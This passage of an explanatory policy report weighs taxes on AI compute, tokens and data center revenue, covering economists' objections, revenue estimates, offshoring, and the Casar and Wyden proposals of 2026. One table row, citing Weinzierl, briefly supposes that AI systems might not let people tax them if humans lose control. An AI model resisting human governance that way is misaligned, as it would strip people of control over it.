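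Albrecht also argues that the tax would compound through the supply chain, saying a 10 percent tariff on car parts can become a 30 percent tax on the finished car. That can happen if the government taxes the same value several times. If it charged 10 percent on chips, again on computing time and again on tokens, and the only cost at each stage were the product of the stage before, tokens would cost 33 percent more. A single tax becomes a smaller share of costs at each stage. Suppose compute makes up half of an AI company's costs, and AI makes up 2 percent of a drug company's. A 10 percent tax on compute then raises the drug company's costs by 0.1 percent. The harm to drug discovery would be small at first but would grow as research depended more on AI.

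Albrecht suggests that the best tax on compute might even be negative. As a company makes more chips, it learns to make them more cheaply, and later buyers benefit. Cheaper compute also lets people invent products that no chipmaker expected, as electricity did. If companies ignore these benefits to others, they will build too little, and a subsidy would correct that. Albrecht does not propose one. He admits that Nvidia may keep most of the gains from learning to make chips, and he is generally wary of arguments that depend on side effects nobody has measured.

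Other economists see a side effect that supports a tax. Santens (2026), in *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All, and the Tax*, describes a paper by Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas, who argue that companies are in an automation arms race that they cannot stop on their own, even when they know it will hurt them. Each company saves money by laying off its own staff but loses sales when other companies lay off people who buy from it. Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax on automation. A compute tax would fit their argument poorly because it would also apply to a weather service that uses AI to improve its forecasts, which does not take customers away from any company.

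### Would workers end up paying?

Albrecht's third objection is that a tax on capital can lower wages. Suppose investors insist on the same return after tax, however much capital they own. If the government taxes their returns at 20 percent, they stop investing until machines are scarce enough to earn 25 percent more before tax. In a textbook economy where capital receives 40 percent of income, the stock of machines eventually falls by 31 percent and wages fall by 14 percent.

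The government cannot fully make up for this by giving workers the revenue. If workers earned $60 of every $100 of output before the tax, they now earn $51.70, and the tax raises $6.90. That gives them $58.60 in total, $1.40 less than before the tax. If investors responded less, the owners would bear some of the burden, and workers could end up better off.

In December 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the technology podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that the usual reasoning will stop holding. Historically, they write, capital and labor have complemented each other. A worker has little use for a third hammer, so adding hammers lowers the return on each one and raises the value of labor. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that machines have not been close substitutes for workers in the United States.

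If robots can use tools in place of workers, more capital no longer makes workers scarce. Owners can keep adding machines without driving down their own returns, and nearly all income eventually goes to them. Many people would get little of it. The richest 1 percent of American households own 54 percent of publicly traded shares, while the bottom 50 percent own 1 percent. The bottom 50 percent hold about half of their wealth in real estate, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to automated production.

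Trammell and Patel conclude that governments will need a high, progressive tax on capital, coordinated across countries. They expect taxing capital to damage growth more than it does today, because an economy that grows by adding machines depends more on saving. They would accept that damage to limit inequality.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) replied in January that they had skipped the transition. He finds it plausible that capital's share of income could rise to 60 or 70 percent, but it can approach 100 percent only if machines replace people perfectly or keep earning enough to justify more investment forever. AI hardware may lose 30 percent of its value each year as better chips appear. If savers also want a 3 percent return, each new machine has to earn at least 33 percent a year, no matter how many already exist. During the transition, he argues, a tax on capital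 would still lower wages, and wages would fall further if machines could more easily replace workers, because firms would cut their equipment more sharply. An international agreement would stop investors from moving their money to avoid the tax, but they could still spend it instead of investing it.

Albrecht has the better argument about the transition if all capital is alike, as it is in his model, where more machines always make workers more productive. In practice, faster computers can help an accountant, while software that takes over her job can lower her pay. If a machine can do everything she does, her wage cannot rise much above the cost of running it, so a tax on the machine would raise her wage. A compute tax applies equally to both uses, so its effect on pay depends on what the computers do.

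Trammell and Patel's argument also supports a compute tax less directly than it may seem. They want a higher rate for richer owners, but a tax on servers would charge a pension fund and a billionaire the same amount per server. In January they added that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally, would not discourage saving in a fully automated economy, as Korinek and Lockwood also think. Trammell and Patel still want to tax capital because a consumption tax would let ownership, and the power that comes with it, become ever more concentrated. Korinek and Lockwood's main calculations give this concern little weight because they are about what people can consume.

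### Buying time

Simon Johnson considers a compute tax as a way to slow automation. Many of these objections do not defeat this argument, because someone who wants to give workers more time can accept that the tax will reduce output for a while.

Martin Beraja of MIT and Nathan Zorzi of Dartmouth have built a formal model of this argument, described in Dartmouth's *Study* (2022). In the model, displaced workers need time to find or train for new jobs and cannot borrow enough to live on in the meantime. A firm ignores this when it decides how soon to automate. It may give up $10,000 of wages this year for $11,000 of savings next year, although the worker needs the $10,000 now. Slowing automation can therefore make the economy work better even if the government does not care about inequality. Zorzi would tax automation only while existing generations are changing jobs, because young people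 can choose occupations less at risk.

But the tax has to delay automation long enough to be useful, and this is much harder with AI than with robots. A firm automates a job once the machine is cheap enough, so a tax delays automation until the price has fallen enough to offset the tax. If the price of a robot falls 5 percent a year, a tax that makes it 10 percent more expensive delays the purchase by nearly two years. If the price of AI falls 13-fold a year, as Roodman and Bye estimate, the same tax delays the purchase by about two weeks. Even a tax that doubled the price would delay it by only a little over three months.

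This calculation leaves out one way a compute tax could work better. The Tax Policy Center warns that taxing the computing used to train models would discourage the training that improves them. That could serve Johnson's purpose, because AI would improve more slowly as well as cost more. But part of the improvement comes from better methods, which would let companies reduce their tax by training with less compute.

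Bayesian Investor's *compute tax* (2026) makes a more drastic version of the argument. The blogger grants Albrecht that the tax has significant economic costs, but expects that within a few years policies should no longer be judged mainly by how much wealth they create. He writes that avoiding ruin matters more. He also concedes that compute could move abroad, though data centers take years to relocate. If the aim is to prevent a disaster, raising revenue hardly matters, and the tax should be compared with direct limits on the most dangerous uses of AI, since a company that expects enormous profits from a better model may simply pay the tax.

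### Tokens or hardware?

Growiec and colleagues compare how different taxes would affect inequality if the government shared the revenue equally. Their model separates hardware, such as chips and robots, from the thinking that directs it, and each is of little use without the other. People or AI software can supply the thinking.

Once AI can do all essential thinking, software stops being scarce because companies can copy it onto any suitable computer. Hardware still takes time and materials to build, so it limits how much the economy can produce. Hardware owners eventually receive nearly all income, and the share going to AI software falls toward zero. A tax on compute therefore keeps reducing inequality in the long run, while a tax on AI software, treated here as equivalent to a token tax, loses its effect.

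The token tax may at first reduce inequality more than a tax on capital, because a few companies own most of the leading AI models. A consumption tax also reduces inequality in the economic model, but less than a tax on hardware does. The results depend on how the government spends the revenue. Spending it on wage subsidies would reduce inequality by less, and spending it on AI subsidies would increase it.

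The finding about token taxes probably does not apply to the taxes that politicians have discussed. If an insurer buys $200,000 of tokens and the AI company spends $100,000 of that on computing, a percentage tax on the sale applies to the full $200,000. The tax would therefore keep much of its base as hardware took a larger share of the price. It would raise less money if companies stopped buying tokens and ran AI on their own machines, but a tax on hardware would still cover those machines.

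Growiec and colleagues study how a compute tax would change who gets the income in a post-labor economy, and they largely assume that people keep investing. Korinek and Lockwood study how much investment the tax would discourage. Their conclusions can both hold even though they seem to contradict each other, because a compute tax can reduce inequality and also discourage a lot of investment.

### Which objections from 2017 still apply?

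| Objection | Who raised it | Does it apply to a compute tax? |
|---|---|---|
| Officials would have to invent a salary for the machine | Varoufakis, 2017 | No |
| A new firm that never employed anyone would owe nothing | Varoufakis, 2017 | No |
| Officials cannot separate machines that replace workers from machines that help them | Summers, 2017 | They no longer have to, but the tax falls on both |
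| The tax would reduce output | Summers, 2017 | Yes |
| New technology benefits people who do not pay for it | Summers, 2017 | Yes, and more strongly |
| Production would move abroad | Summers, 2017 | Yes |
| Automation may create jobs | Bessen, 2017 | Yes |
| The tax would raise the cost of work that replaces nobody, such as weather forecasting | Restrepo, 2026 | Yes, and much more than for robots |
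| AI systems might not let people tax them | Weinzierl, 2025 | New, and only if people lose control of AI |

The problems with a robot tax that a compute tax avoids are mostly administrative. Luke's farm and a new competitor would pay the same rate for the same computing, and nobody would argue about what Ken the harvester driver might have earned. The economic objections remain, and Summers's point about innovation is stronger for compute. A government could tax robots without taxing research laboratories, but the same chips can both design drugs and process insurance claims.

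Some of the work AI does is also easier to move abroad than the work robots do. A robot that cleans hotel rooms has to be in the hotel, but the computer that answers the hotel's emails can be in another country. Bessen's objection matters less to someone who only wants revenue, since the tax raises money whether or not AI destroys jobs. But if AI creates as many jobs as it eliminates, taxes on wages will keep bringing in money and the government will have less need for a new tax.

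The argument for helping low-paid workers does not yet apply to compute if AI hurts engineers before machine operators. Growiec and colleagues cite their own separate work, in which taxing AI can become the best policy once knowledge workers are worse off than manual workers.

A token tax on consumers avoids most of these problems. It does not tax drug research or factories, and an AI company could not escape it by moving its servers. But a business like Alder Insurance that replaces its clerks with AI would pay nothing, so this tax, the version economists object to least, would do almost nothing to slow the automation that made people want a tax.

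## Is there a revenue gap, and could a compute tax fill it?

The federal government ran a $1.99 trillion deficit in fiscal 2026, but AI did not cause it. Total revenue set a record, and payroll tax revenue came within 1 percent of CBO's forecast. People who want a compute tax to replace lost revenue are preparing for a loss that has barely begun. At the rates politicians have discussed, the tax would raise enough to help the workers AI has displaced so far, but only a small fraction of what payroll taxes bring in.

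### Are workers losing ground?

In the third quarter of 2026, workers received 52.7 percent of the value of what nonfarm businesses produced, the lowest share in records going back to 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). A year earlier, the share was 53.8 percent (Fortune, 2026). Commerce Department data put employees' pay and benefits at 49.6 percent of all income earned in the economy. By that measure, employees could receive less than half in 2026 for the first time since records began in 1929, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

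Hourly compensation still grew 0.7 percent after inflation over the year, but output per hour grew 2.4 percent.

ITIF argues that the share of income that workers lost went to housing and self-employment, and that the share going to machinery and other productive capital did not rise. But it relies on an article it published in 2020, before the AI boom. Baker (2026), in *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High*, reports that after-tax corporate profits grew from 5.8 percent of GDP in 2000 to 10.7 percent in late 2024 and 12.2 percent in the third quarter of 2026. These profits exclude the value of people's homes and the earnings of the self-employed.

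Tax cuts explain part of that increase, and AI is only one of many sources of profit. Between 2019 and mid-2026, profits rose 303 percent in computers and electronics but 590 percent in fossil fuels. Labor's share had also been falling for decades before ChatGPT, and GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalization among the causes.

Michel prefers a measure that subtracts taxes and depreciation, and finds labor's share close to its long-run average of 69 percent. He has a point about depreciation, because firms that buy more computers must spend more of their income replacing them. But companies subtract depreciation before they report a profit, so depreciation cannot explain why profits have grown. ITIF and Michel are right that the record low is weak evidence about AI, but they are less convincing when they say that no income has shifted from workers to capital.

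The job figures show little damage so far. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, although payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, and 319,000 more construction jobs than usual because of data centers.

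If all 208,000 people had earned $60,000 and never worked again, the federal government would lose about $3 billion a year in taxes on their wages, or 0.05 percent of its revenue. The extra construction workers would pay about $4.5 billion at the same wage, if they would otherwise have been unemployed, but only until they finish the buildings. Goldman's count misses firms that stop hiring and includes some that use AI as an excuse for layoffs. The count is also growing more slowly. Companies attributed only about 1,200 layoffs to AI in October (Wilkins 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*), compared with an average of about 5,000 a month since May 2023.

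Goldman expects much larger job losses later. In October, it estimated that AI could displace one in 11 workers and thought most of the layoffs would not come until a recession (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). That would be about 15 million people. If they all earned $60,000 a year and none found another job, the government would lose about $220 billion a year in taxes on wages.

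### How far would labor's share have to fall?

A growing economy can bring in more tax even while workers receive less of it. ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026) calculates how far labor's share would have to fall before revenue did:

1. In the base year, labor receives 57 percent of GDP, and the government collects about 17 percent of GDP, or $4.7 trillion.
2. GDP then grows at its average rate for 2004 to 2024, about 4.5 percent a year including inflation. If labor's share stays the same, revenue rises to about $4.9 trillion.
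3. Every dollar that moves from wages to capital costs the government 17 cents, the average tax rate on labor. ITIF assumes that the government collects nothing on that dollar once it has moved.
4. Revenue drops below $4.7 trillion only if this loss is larger than the gain from growth.

The two tax figures are both about 17 percent, so they cancel out. If growth is *g* a year, labor's share has to fall by 1 − 1/(1 + *g*)^*n* within *n* years. That is about 4.3 percentage points after one year and more than 35 points after ten. ITIF lowers the share one whole point at a time, so it reports that the share would have to reach 52 percent in one year or 21 percent in ten.

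The arithmetic is right, and the third step works against ITIF's conclusion, since profits do bring in some tax. The comparison with the base year is the weak point. If revenue stayed at $4.7 trillion for ten years, it would fall from 17 to about 11 percent of GDP, and ITIF would still say the tax base had not eroded. Meanwhile the government's costs would keep growing, partly because Social Security bases each new retiree's pension on wages, which rise over time.

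The result also depends on growth. If the economy grows 2 percent a year, a drop of about 2 points in labor's share would be enough to reduce revenue. ITIF calls a rapid decline implausible because the share has fallen by an average of only 0.1 points a year over 73 years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure fell by 1.1 points in the latest year, though that is only about a quarter of the fall ITIF's test requires. Federal revenue in dollars will probably keep rising, as ITIF expects, but it could still fall well short of what the same economy would have generated if labor's share had held steady.

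John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab estimate that federal revenue in 2030 could be $216 billion higher than CBO forecasts if AI makes the economy grow quickly, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026). The gain would be about twice as large if labor's share of income held steady. The shift from wages to capital would therefore cost the government roughly another $216 billion, because capital is taxed more lightly. CBO expects a $2.2 trillion deficit that year, so even the full gain would not come close to closing it, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026).

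### Four futures for the federal debt

Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate how AI could affect federal debt over 30 years. They start from CBO's forecast that the debt will grow from 101 to 175 percent of GDP, and assume that Congress does not change its policies.

| What AI does | Extra productivity growth per year | Fall in number of workers | Extra GDP after 30 years | Debt after 30 years, as a share of GDP |
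|---|---|---|---|---|
| No more than CBO already expects | None | None | None | 175% |
| Raises everyone's income in proportion | 0.5 points | None | 16% | 136% |
| Raises only the income of the richest fifth | 0.5 points | None | 16% | 126% |
| Does the same, but also displaces workers | 0.5 points | 2% | 16% | 126% |
| Displaces many workers for good, with all gains going to rich owners of capital | 1 point | 6% | 35% | 126% |

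AI improves the budget in every scenario, even with heavy job losses, mostly because federal spending grows more slowly than the economy. Pensions that people already receive, for example, rise with prices rather than wages, so they would shrink relative to a fast-growing economy. In the scenario where everyone gains, debt is 39 points lower. Slower spending growth accounts for 30 of those points, and higher revenue relative to GDP accounts for only 2. Dynan and colleagues warn that the gain may be partly illusory, because Congress has usually let many kinds of spending keep up with GDP.

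In the last scenario, AI adds twice as much to annual productivity growth as in the others, but debt falls no further than when the richest fifth gain from both work and capital. This is because capital income is taxed at a lower rate, which Dynan and colleagues put at 15 percent, compared with 25.9 percent for the richest fifth's income as a whole. If the gains went to both wages and capital, debt would fall to about 81 percent of GDP. The shift of income from labor to capital cuts the improvement almost in half, so the Tax Policy Center reverses the effect when it writes that debt falls most with such a shift.

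Gates worried about losing the taxes that displaced workers used to pay. Dynan and colleagues do not estimate this loss, but they think it might be small if those workers were badly paid. If 6 percent of today's workforce, about 10 million people, lost jobs that paid $60,000 a year, the government would collect about $145 billion less annually. A 15 percent tax on what their employers no longer spent on them would recover about $100 billion of that.

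Price and Suresh (2026), in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, expect a bigger loss because they think AI will replace highly paid office workers, who pay much of the income tax. The corporate tax rate would have to roughly double to match the rate on labor. Even that would not help much if AI companies competed so hard that they sold AI at cost, because businesses would then have to cut their prices, leaving little profit to tax. Price and Suresh somewhat overstate the danger by saying that 84 percent of federal revenue comes from labor, since that figure includes income tax on investments. Falling prices are a more serious problem, and they would also affect a compute tax, because a percentage tax on AI raises less when AI gets cheaper.

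### What could a compute tax raise?

The answer depends first on what the government taxes. US investment in AI hardware is $697 billion higher than in 2022, according to a Goldman Sachs report covered in *高盛AI报告* (2026) on the Chinese financial site 中财网. About $700 billion is a fair base for a tax on chips and servers, though slightly low because it omits what firms were already spending in 2022.

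AI companies' sales are a smaller tax base. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), or $68 billion a year at that pace. If its competitors together sold about twice as much, which is a guess, the total would be roughly $200 billion a year, including sales to foreign customers.

The table compares the revenue with the $1,812 billion that payroll taxes raised in fiscal 2026 and shows how large a basic income the revenue would fund. Paying every adult $100 a month, a tenth of what Yang proposed, would cost about $300 billion a year.

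| Tax rate | Raised from $700 billion of hardware | Share of payroll taxes | Monthly payment per adult | Raised from $200 billion of AI sales | Share of payroll taxes | Monthly payment per adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $7 billion | 0.4% | $2 | $2 billion | 0.1% | $0.67 |
| 3% | $21 billion | 1.2% | $7 | $6 billion | 0.3% | $2 |
| 10% | $70 billion | 3.9% | $23 | $20 billion | 1.1% | $7 |
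| 25% | $175 billion | 9.7% | $58 | $50 billion | 2.8% | $17 |
| 100% | $700 billion | 39% | $233 | $200 billion | 11% | $67 |

These are upper limits because they assume nobody buys less. Companies would also deduct the tax from their profits, so the Treasury could lose up to 21 cents of corporate tax for each dollar it collected.

At any tax rate politicians have discussed, a compute tax would raise "a little bit of money," as Korinek said. Paying every adult even $100 a month would require a 43 percent tax on hardware. A basic income of $15,000 a year for every person would cost more than $5 trillion, according to Dynan and colleagues, or about seven times the entire hardware base.

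Michel notes that even a 100 percent tax on next year's AI spending, optimistically projected at $1.4 trillion, would not cover the federal deficit. The version published by the Cato Institute (2026) links the projection to Goldman Sachs. He is right, but payroll taxes do not cover the deficit either, and they still raise enough to matter. A 10 percent tax on hardware would bring in almost a fifth as much as the corporate income tax.

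The tax looks more useful if the aim is to help displaced workers. Amodei's 3 percent tax on $200 billion of sales would raise $6 billion. That could provide $7,500 a year each in wage insurance of the kind Shiller proposed to 800,000 people, nearly four times the number of layoffs in Goldman's count.

A compute tax looks worse if the aim is to replace the tax revenue from lost wages. Suppose AI permanently displaced the 15 million workers in Goldman's estimate, and their employers spent $40,000 a year on AI in place of each $60,000 salary. AI companies would sell about $620 billion more a year, so the tax base would grow as wages were lost. But even after counting the extra corporate tax on the employers' profits, the government would be short by about $140 billion. A 3 percent tax on the added AI sales would raise less than $19 billion, and filling the gap would take a rate of about 22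 percent. If competition then halved the price of AI, the necessary rate would rise, even if the employers' savings brought in more corporate tax.

### More money or slower AI

The Tax Policy Center argues that a tax that greatly reduces the use of AI shrinks its own base, while one that raises a lot of money can do little to slow AI down. A simple formula shows why. Let *B* be spending on AI hardware before the tax, *t* the tax as a share of the price, and *e* the elasticity of demand. If buyers pay the whole tax:

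Revenue = *t* × *B* × (1 + *t*)^(−*e*)

The last part of the formula is the share of purchases that remains after the tax. The table sets *B* at $700 billion and compares an elasticity of 0.5, where buyers react little, with one of 3, where they react strongly.

| Tax rate | Fall in purchases if *e* = 0.5 | Revenue if *e* = 0.5 | Fall in purchases if *e* = 3 | Revenue if *e* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
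| 10% | 5% | $67 billion | 25% | $53 billion |
| 25% | 11% | $157 billion | 49% | $90 billion |
| 50% | 18% | $286 billion | 70% | $104 billion |
| 100% | 29% | $495 billion | 88% | $88 billion |

If buyers hardly react to the tax, the government can raise almost $500 billion by doubling the price of hardware, but firms still buy 71 percent as much as before. If they react strongly, a 50 percent tax stops most purchases and raises about $104 billion, the most that any rate can raise. A higher rate slows AI further but brings in less revenue.

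The conflict is milder at low rates. Raising the rate from 10 to 25 percent brings in more money and slows AI more at either elasticity, so a government that wants a little of each can have both. Arnold's aim of replacing taxes on work depends on a low elasticity, while Johnson's aim of slowing automation depends on a high one.

Nobody has measured the long-run elasticity for AI hardware. Korean firms responded to higher robot prices even more strongly than the higher elasticity used here implies, though partly by changing when they bought. ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* predicts that large technology firms would absorb a tax while small firms cut back. If so, most of the revenue would come from the large firms, which the tax would barely slow.

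A slowdown might also be short. If AI spending were on track to grow from $1 trillion in 2026 to $1.4 trillion in 2027, a tax that cut the 2027 total by a quarter would still leave spending slightly higher than in 2026.

According to the Tax Policy Center, a tax on windfall profits would avoid the conflict because it would not discourage investment, but such profits are hard to identify, and many AI companies may not earn them for years. The center would rather strengthen existing taxes on capital income. It fears that a narrow AI tax would create a "fiscal illusion" that Congress had dealt with the debt. That concern is reasonable for a tax meant to replace payroll taxes, but not for one that funds a small program for displaced workers.

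### Could the computing move abroad?

The revenue estimates above assume that the hardware stays in the United States. Michel thinks a heavy tax would drive AI development offshore, and ITIF says that companies are already looking at sites in Brazil and Mexico. ITIF attributes this to resistance from American policymakers rather than to taxes, so the example shows that companies can move but not how high a tax would make them do so.

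Training is the easiest work to move. A company trains a model before any customer uses it, so the data center can be wherever electricity is cheap and permits are quick. Afterward the company can copy the finished model to servers anywhere.

Answering customers' requests is only somewhat harder to move. Finland is roughly 7,000 kilometers from the data centers of northern Virginia, and a signal in optical fiber can make the round trip in about 0.07 seconds. Someone talking to an AI system on the phone might notice the delay, especially if real cables took a longer route, but an insurer waiting ten seconds for a model to read a claim would not. Work that involves medical or government records may have to stay because laws or contracts restrict where the data can go.

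Existing data centers will not move either, since their owners have already paid for the buildings and power connections. But servers last only about five years, and a company can put the replacements elsewhere. At the costs used earlier, a one-gigawatt data center holds about $25 billion of servers and costs $8.5 billion a year. A 10 percent tax on the servers would come to $2.5 billion, or $500 million a year over five years, adding about 6 percent to the annual cost. A foreign site would then be worth considering if its costs were less than 6 percent above those of an American site before the tax. Slow construction or an unreliable power supply could easily outweigh that saving, but probably not the saving from avoiding a 50 percent tax.

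Taxing AI where customers use it removes most of the reason to move the servers. If Alder Insurance in Ohio buys $200,000 of AI, a 3 percent tax on the sale is $6,000 whether the chips are in Virginia or Finland. Foreign AI companies would owe the same tax as American ones, and American companies would owe nothing on their exports. The tax base would be smaller, though, because it would exclude sales to foreign customers. Alder could also avoid the tax by having an Irish subsidiary buy the AI and process the claims there. The work would then leave the country along with the computing, and officials would have to decide whether Alder was really using the AI in Ohio.

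On November 20, 2026, President Trump said he would put a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers abroad, because otherwise "China will take all of them." Mollman (2026) reports in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* that he also said his administration would block a planned data center in Finland. Daly and Cooper (2026) report in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* that he had not yet told his officials about the plan and gave no details of how he would enforce it.

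Trump did not name a legal authority for the tax or say whether it would cover existing sites. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta already run data centers overseas, and Oracle has built some, according to Inquisitr's *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on companies building data centers abroad* (2026). Many serve customers in their host countries, so a tax on all of them would penalize ordinary foreign business as well as attempts to avoid American taxes.

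Trump wants more data centers in the United States, whereas many supporters of a compute tax want fewer or slower ones. Still, his penalty would make a domestic compute tax harder to avoid, at least for American companies. A foreign company could build the Finnish data center instead and rent it to them, unless the law also covered rented computing. And if the penalty were high enough to stop all American companies from building abroad, it would raise no revenue.

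## What have lawmakers proposed since May 2026?

Since May 2026, Democrats in Congress and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed taxes on AI companies' sales and shares, and on data centers' revenue and electricity. None of the main bills would tax the amount of computing. In a May article, Representative Greg Casar suggested measuring compute, but his August bill would tax tokens or sales. Congress has passed none of these proposals.

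### Casar's tax on tokens or revenue

In *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, Casar (2026) proposed measuring both the number of tokens and the computing power behind them, including training. The AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which he introduced on August 6, still measures tokens but replaces computing power with revenue.

Under the bill, a company pays 2 percent of the market value of the tokens it processes or 3 percent of its AI sales, whichever is higher. Sales include certain transactions with affiliated companies, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Without that rule, a company could sell AI to its own subsidiary for almost nothing. PolicyRisk notes that the bill excludes some research and nonprofit uses.

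Anthropic's sales were running at $68 billion a year in the third quarter. If all of them counted, a year's tax would be:

1. **Revenue measure:** 3 percent of $68 billion is $2.04 billion.
2. **Token measure:** if customers used $68 billion worth of tokens and Anthropic gave away another $10 billion worth, 2 percent of $78 billion is $1.56 billion.
3. **Tax due:** the higher amount, $2.04 billion.

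The token measure produces the higher tax only when a company's tokens are worth more than one and a half times its AI sales. Anthropic's tokens would have to be worth more than $102 billion. The measure is more likely to raise the tax on a company that gives most of its AI away, for instance in a free search engine.

Because the bill drops compute, a start-up that spent two years and $5 billion training a model would probably owe nothing until people used the model. Under Casar's May proposal, it would have owed tax. Companies would still owe tax under the bill long before they owed corporate income tax. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all have sales, but according to Ramzanali they make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax.

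### A tax rate that follows unemployment

The 2 and 3 percent rates apply while unemployment is at or below 5 percent, and they rise if it goes above that. The bill measures unemployment by U-4, which adds to the official count people who want a job but have stopped looking because they think there is none for them. The official rate was 4.0 percent in November, and U-4 is usually a few tenths of a point higher, so the starting rates would apply today.

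Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, presents the tax as a kind of insurance. She says in Rep. Greg Casar's press release that the tax "will raise little revenue" if Silicon Valley is wrong about AI replacing millions of workers. That is only partly true, because the tax applies to AI sales whether or not anyone loses a job. If every insurer followed Birch, which kept its clerks and used AI to handle more claims, AI companies would still owe 3 percent of their AI sales.

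Unemployment can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI. In a recession caused by a banking crisis, AI companies would face a higher tax rate just as their customers were cutting back. The Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency, which would help in another pandemic but perhaps not in an ordinary recession. AI could also hurt workers without raising the unemployment rate. A graduate who cannot find a first job and goes back to school does not count as unemployed, even under U-4.

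All the revenue would go to a new Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department, modeled on the New Deal agency that employed millions of people in the 1930s. States, cities, tribes, schools, unions and nonprofits would compete for grants to hire people in fields such as child care, housing and local news. The jobs would have to be full-time (at least 30 hours a week) and come with health coverage similar to that of federal employees and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Up to a fifth of the money could go to training.

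The starting rates would fund a small program. At $80,000 a year per job, including benefits, Anthropic's $2.04 billion would fund about 25,500 jobs. A 3 percent tax on AI companies' combined sales of about $200 billion would fund about 75,000. Employing a million people would cost $80 billion a year, or 40 percent of those sales.

Casar expects revenue to grow along with AI, but at a 3 percent tax rate it would grow far too slowly to keep up with job losses. If AI displaced the 15 million workers in Goldman Sachs's estimate and AI sales rose by $620 billion as a result, the tax would bring in about $25 billion, enough to employ roughly 300,000 people, or 2 percent of those displaced. The program therefore depends on the tax rate rising with unemployment. Casar's article compares this to the fee that supports telephone service for poor households. Regulators adjust that fee every quarter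 to raise the money they need.

He also answers the objection that the tax would slow AI adoption by calling the slowdown "a feature as much as a bug." But a 3 percent charge, like Amodei's token tax, would hardly slow adoption.

### Wyden's tax on data center revenue

Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate's tax-writing committee, published an AI plan the same day Casar introduced his bill. It joined about half a dozen competing Democratic approaches to AI, according to NOTUS's *Democrats’ Split on AI Grows as a New Plan Emerges*. Some progressives wanted to pause all data center construction.

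The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) would place an excise tax on the gross receipts of companies that operate data centers in the United States. Gross receipts are everything customers pay a company, with no deduction for costs. The staff promised a "low single-digit rate" without choosing one.

This is the closest proposal to a compute tax, because computing is most of what an AI data center sells. A 3 percent tax on a center's revenue is in effect a 3 percent tax on the price of its computing, storage and data transmission. For Alder's AI, which uses $100,000 of computing a year, the tax would be $3,000. It would not apply to the AI company's own profit, research or staff costs.

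A company that uses its own data center receives no payment for the computing, so a simple tax on receipts would miss it. Wyden's staff would therefore set minimum receipts equal to the cost of running the center, including part of the price of its equipment, plus a profit margin. The operator would pay tax on the minimum or its actual receipts, whichever was higher.

A one-gigawatt data center, for example, costs about $8.5 billion a year. With a 15 percent margin, its minimum receipts would be about $9.8 billion. A 3 percent tax on those receipts would be $293 million, even if the owner used all the computing itself.

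The staff suggested applying this rule to operators with more than $25 billion of data center assets. The rule would also cover a data center that supplies more than half its services to one customer, if that customer spends at least $2 billion a year on such services. An AI company that rents all its computing could therefore cause the data center it rents from to be covered.

The staff would exempt internet infrastructure, small in-house computer departments and small local operators that don't sell to the technology giants. For all but the largest companies, equipment from before 2024 would also reduce the tax. If a data center had $1 million of equipment from 2023 and $4 million from 2025, its tax would fall by 20 percent. This reduction would matter less each year as operators replaced their old servers. Data centers in space would owe tax on services to American customers, but the staff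 had not decided how to treat centers in other countries.

On October 23, Wyden released the plan as draft legislation, which would also end several tax breaks for data centers, including immediate deductions for equipment and research tax credits. He also released a second draft bill to pay for longer and broader unemployment benefits and for "Transition Wages," which would support people displaced by AI while they retrain. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, Michael Bennet and Elizabeth Warren joined him on the second bill, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026).

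### Could a 3 percent tax take all the profit?

Michel (2026), in *Senator Wyden’s AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100*, objects that a tax on revenue ignores whether a company can afford to pay it. He uses an example modeled by Jared Walczak of the Tax Foundation, a $1 billion data center with $220 million of revenue and a 15 percent profit margin before tax. A 3 percent tax on that revenue is $6.6 million, or 20 percent of the center's $33 million profit.

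Walczak estimated that other federal, state and local taxes already take from 24 percent of the center's profit in Charlotte, North Carolina, to 80 percent in Santa Clara County, California. Adding 20 points raises the total to 44 percent in Charlotte and 100 percent in Santa Clara County.

The share of profit that the tax takes equals the tax rate divided by the profit margin.

| Profit margin before tax | Profit on $220 million of revenue | 3% tax on revenue | Tax as a share of profit |
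|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $66 million | $6.6 million | 10% |
| 15% | $33 million | $6.6 million | 20% |
| 10% | $22 million | $6.6 million | 30% |
| 3% | $6.6 million | $6.6 million | 100% |

Michel finds that total taxes would exceed the center's profit in four of the 12 places Walczak studied if its profit margin were 10 percent. *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* (Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, 2026) makes the same point with a 4 percent tax, which can take 40 or even 200 percent of a company's net income, depending on its costs.

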